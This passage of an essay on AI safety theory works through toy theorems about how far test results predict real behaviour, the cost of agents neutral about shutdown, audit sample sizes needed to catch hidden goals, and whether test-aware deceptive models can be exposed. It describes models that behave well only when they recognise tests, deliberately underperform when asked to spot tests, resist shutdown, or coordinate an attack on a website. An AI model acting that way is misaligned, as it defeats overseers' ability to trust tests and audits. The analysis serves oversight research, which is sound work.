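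$$\text{rate of misbehaviour in real work} \le \text{rate in tests} + \tau.$$

But τ may be large. If a model writes that it may be in a test in 90 per cent of tests but in only 30 per cent of real jobs, τ is at least 0.6. A model with a perfect record in tests could then still misbehave in 60 per cent of real jobs. Failing to find such a difference doesn't show that τ is small, because the model may be responding to a feature that nobody has checked.

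A more useful theorem would apply even when the model can distinguish tests from real work, as long as the difference hardly affects how much it values each option. Suppose the model assigns each option a value between 0 and 1, and this value changes by at most κ between the two settings. If the safe option's value is at least x higher than every other option's in tests, it is at least x − 2κ higher in real work. With x = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the lead in real work is at least 0.3. A developer could then predict that the model will choose the safe option, provided it reliably chooses any option that leads by at least 0.3.

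That prediction could determine whether the model may act without someone approving each step. The algebra takes one line, but nobody knows how to measure κ. Choices in tests can't reveal it, for the same reasons they can't reveal an agent's goals and beliefs together. Anthropic's edited transcript suggests a rough substitute, which is to change the evidence that a situation is real and see whether the model changes its choice. This works only for the cues the editors think of, and only if the model believes them.

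Researchers could also try to change the model's belief directly through its internal activations, but Levine describes current methods as often brittle and unreliable. Of the four results, this one is probably the furthest away. It depends less on a better proof than on a method, with a known error, for connecting a model's internals to what it values.

### The cost of not caring about shutdown

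Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about when they shut down. Developers will want to know how much useful work they would lose by using such agents, which they could learn from a theorem.

A neutral agent accepts the chances of early and late shutdown it is given, while an ordinary agent may give up some value to change them. Suppose the ordinary agent gives up k points to shift a share s of the probability from earlier to later shutdown, and the value of the work differs by at most D points between shutdown times. If both agents work equally well in the time they have, the neutral agent scores at most sD − k points less than the ordinary agent. In the earlier example of the model that drafts a speech, s is 0.3, D is 5 and k is 1, so the neutral agent loses 0.5 points out of a possible 6.5, or about 8 per cent.

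The loss could be much greater if the agent itself chooses between jobs of different lengths. If it picks evenly among n lengths and nearly all the value lies in one of them, it gets little more than 1/n of the best possible result. It could therefore lose up to half the value with two lengths and up to 90 per cent with ten. Thorstad is right that the number of coins lost has no upper limit, but the fraction lost can't exceed 1 − 1/n.

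Developers would be glad to lose some of this competence. Interfering with its own shutdown may let an agent finish more speeches, but the training is meant to prevent that. It would be a loss, though, if the agent never asked its user for another hour, even when the hour would obviously help. A useful theorem would therefore count the two kinds of loss separately. Its premises would include how often jobs offer a chance to gain time and how much that time is worth, which a developer could estimate from records of past work. A company might accept a 2 per cent loss in exchange for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, but is unlikely to accept 30 per cent.

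This is probably the easiest of the four results to obtain, at least for exactly neutral agents and a short list of shutdown times. It would be harder to cover agents like the fine-tuned Qwen model, which was only approximately neutral. The theorem would also be of little use if further training removed the gaps, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a reason to think this could happen.

### How rarely a goal can show itself

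Anthropic treats the lack of evidence of hidden goals in its tests as a sign that its models don't have them. The strength of that sign depends on how often a test would reveal such a goal. If each test independently reveals it with probability p, the chance that n tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires 2,995 tests if p is 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million if p is 1 in a million.

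A theorem would improve on this baseline if it proved that a goal must change an agent's behavior at some minimum rate to have much influence on events. In a toy version, suppose a hidden goal raises the probability of some final outcome by G, compared with an agent that only does its job, and a single departure from the job can raise that probability by at most c. The effects of these departures must add up to G, so the agent must depart from its job at least G/c times per run on average.

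With G = 0.2 and c = 0.01, that means at least 20 departures per run. If a run contains 2,000 actions, at least 1 action in 100 is a departure. An auditor who examines 299 actions, each from a different randomly chosen run, then has a 95 per cent chance of including one. But if a single action can decide the outcome, c is 1, and the agent needs to depart only once in five runs, or once in 10,000 actions. The auditor would then have to examine nearly 30,000 actions for the same chance.

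The result would therefore help developers decide how many actions to audit before giving a model more access, and which actions to split among several independent approvals. Splitting an action lowers c and forces an agent with a hidden goal to reveal itself more often.

The auditor has to sample real work, because an agent that recognizes tests can avoid departures during them. The auditor also has to recognize departures. If the auditor recognizes only one in ten, the rate of visible departures in the favourable case falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the auditor again needs 2,995 samples. A goal that influences only choices between equally reasonable actions would be hardest to spot.

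The toy version assumes that someone can say what an agent without the hidden goal would have done, and how much one action can matter. Both are possible in a simulated company or a fixed software project. This is much harder when the agent has internet access, because a single message can have consequences that nobody can list.

### When passing tests cannot be enough

An impossibility result could also change decisions by showing that no amount of behavioural testing would justify the confidence a developer needs. Such a result would depend on how well a model can recognize tests. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and fails to recognize a fraction e of tests. Each test then exposes it with probability at most e.

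Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model is deceptive in this way, and the model then passes 2,995 tests.

- If e is 1 in 1,000, the tests would have exposed a deceptive model 95 per cent of the time, so the developer can lower its estimate to about 0.3 per cent.
- If e is 1 in 10,000, they would have exposed it only 26 per cent of the time, and the estimate falls only to 3.8 per cent.
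- If e is 0, the estimate stays at 5 per cent however many tests the model passes.

A developer could estimate e by asking the model to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real work, although a deceptive model might do badly on purpose. If e were very small, the developer could no longer treat test results as sufficient evidence about hidden goals. It would need evidence from the model's internals, close monitoring of real work, or tighter limits on what the model can access.

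The simplest form of this result needs hardly any proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed chess player already illustrates it. But the possibility of such a model doesn't show that training ever produces one. A stronger theorem would put a lower limit on how often a given kind of training produces models that behave well only when they recognize tests. Proving it would require a theory of what networks learn, which doesn't yet exist.

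The simple version might also change less than its supporters hope. OpenAI already uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them, and Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. The result would matter most where a company relies heavily on its alignment tests to argue that hidden misalignment is unlikely.

### The case for working on theory

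Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that experiments can't answer the most important questions about powerful agents. Such agents don't exist yet, and Altair expects them to be deadly by default, so building one to see what it does would not be worth it. In Altair's view, existing models don't help either, because they don't display the phenomenon in question. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information, since they know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but don't yet understand what follows from it. Altair compares this work to computer science, where people invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could perform any computation.

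A commenter on Altair's post argued that researchers do have agents to study, namely humans and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. The commenter also suspects that computation is a misleading example because it was unusually easy to formalize. People forget the cases in which elegant mathematics failed to describe the world, which far outnumber the successes they remember.

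Another participant pointed out that relativity, information theory and Turing machines owe a great deal to reasoning from first principles, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. They argued that an approach should be judged by how valuable its successes are. The first commenter answered that such theories succeeded only because scientists then checked them against observations and discarded the ones that failed.

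The commenter is right that a theory needs contact with real systems, and more of those systems now behave in ways that concern Altair. Levine notes that in July 2026, an AI agent gave hundreds of other agents the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, and they adopted it. Investigators studied the attack by reading the agents' written reasoning. But Altair's argument still holds for agents that could do irreversible harm, because nobody can collect 3 million trials of an agent if one bad trial would be a catastrophe.

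Proving a theorem also takes less human work than it used to. According to Levine, people did nearly all mathematics without AI until very recently, but AI systems now help discover and prove results, often supplying a formal proof that a computer can check.

An example closer to AI safety involves programs that can read each other's source code. Levine cites an automated system by Duclaux and colleagues that writes machine-checked proofs that particular pairs of such programs will cooperate. If someone precisely stated the theorem about neutral agents or the limit on hidden goals, an AI system might well prove it within days.

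### Choosing the right statement

A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is the one a safety team needs. Levine imagines a tool that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A theorem about how much usefulness an agent loses by being neutral could easily have the same problem if it used the measure of usefulness that Thorstad criticized.

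A high success rate doesn't remove this problem. The tool in Levine's example has a high pass rate because its benchmark is full of short problems that follow familiar templates, while the mathematician needs one difficult lemma. Similarly, the commenter who criticized Altair points out that a proof that an algorithm's running time grows only moderately with problem size is of little use if the constants are so large that nobody can run the algorithm. A safety theorem with a correct but very loose bound would also be of little use.

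Choosing the right statement to prove is hard. This is a serious objection to leaving theoretical research entirely to AI, but a weaker one to using AI for proofs, because a person can choose the statement and have a model try to prove it. Faster proofs also reduce the time lost to a bad choice, since a researcher can try several definitions in a week and drop those that lead to trivial theorems. Someone still has to notice that a theorem is trivial or irrelevant, however, and relatively few people know both the mathematics and how developers make safety decisions.

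### Time and the case for experiments

Theory may also arrive too late. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to greatly speed up AI research within the next year or two, and warns that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. A theorem that took three years to find and two more to apply would not help prevent an attempt that early.

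Yet Christiano's main job is to lead the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. The two positions are compatible because a backup can be worth working on even if it probably won't be ready in time. Christiano also thinks developers should probably slow down now, which would give theorists more time.

Experiments have influenced decisions more than theorems have so far. OpenAI's trial of its long-running model led to a pause, new tests and improved training, and its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a release. Experiments can also correct a theory's assumptions. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for the prizes they ranked highly, so a model's stated preferences may not predict its effort.

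Supporters of theory can answer that these successes all involved failures that somebody saw. OpenAI wrote its new tests after the model had misbehaved, which is acceptable only when the first failure does limited damage. Supporters of experiments can reasonably reply that three of the four results above depend on a quantity, such as κ or e, that researchers don't yet know how to measure reliably, and that only experiments can show whether they can. AI also speeds up experiments, so easier proofs don't automatically favour theory.

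Time spent on theorems does not always come at the expense of experiments. Levine addresses mathematicians with no experience in AI safety, most of whom would not otherwise be training models or designing tests. Their time is probably less scarce than that of people who can judge whether a theorem's premises fit a real system.

That favours starting with results that researchers can already check on small models. For the limit on hidden goals, they could train an agent to pursue a known secondary goal in a simulated office, estimate c, the most a single action can advance that goal, and count how often the agent departs from its job. If the count falls below G/c, their estimate of c must be wrong. They would then know, after a few weeks' work, that they can't yet measure c well enough to apply the theorem to a real agent.
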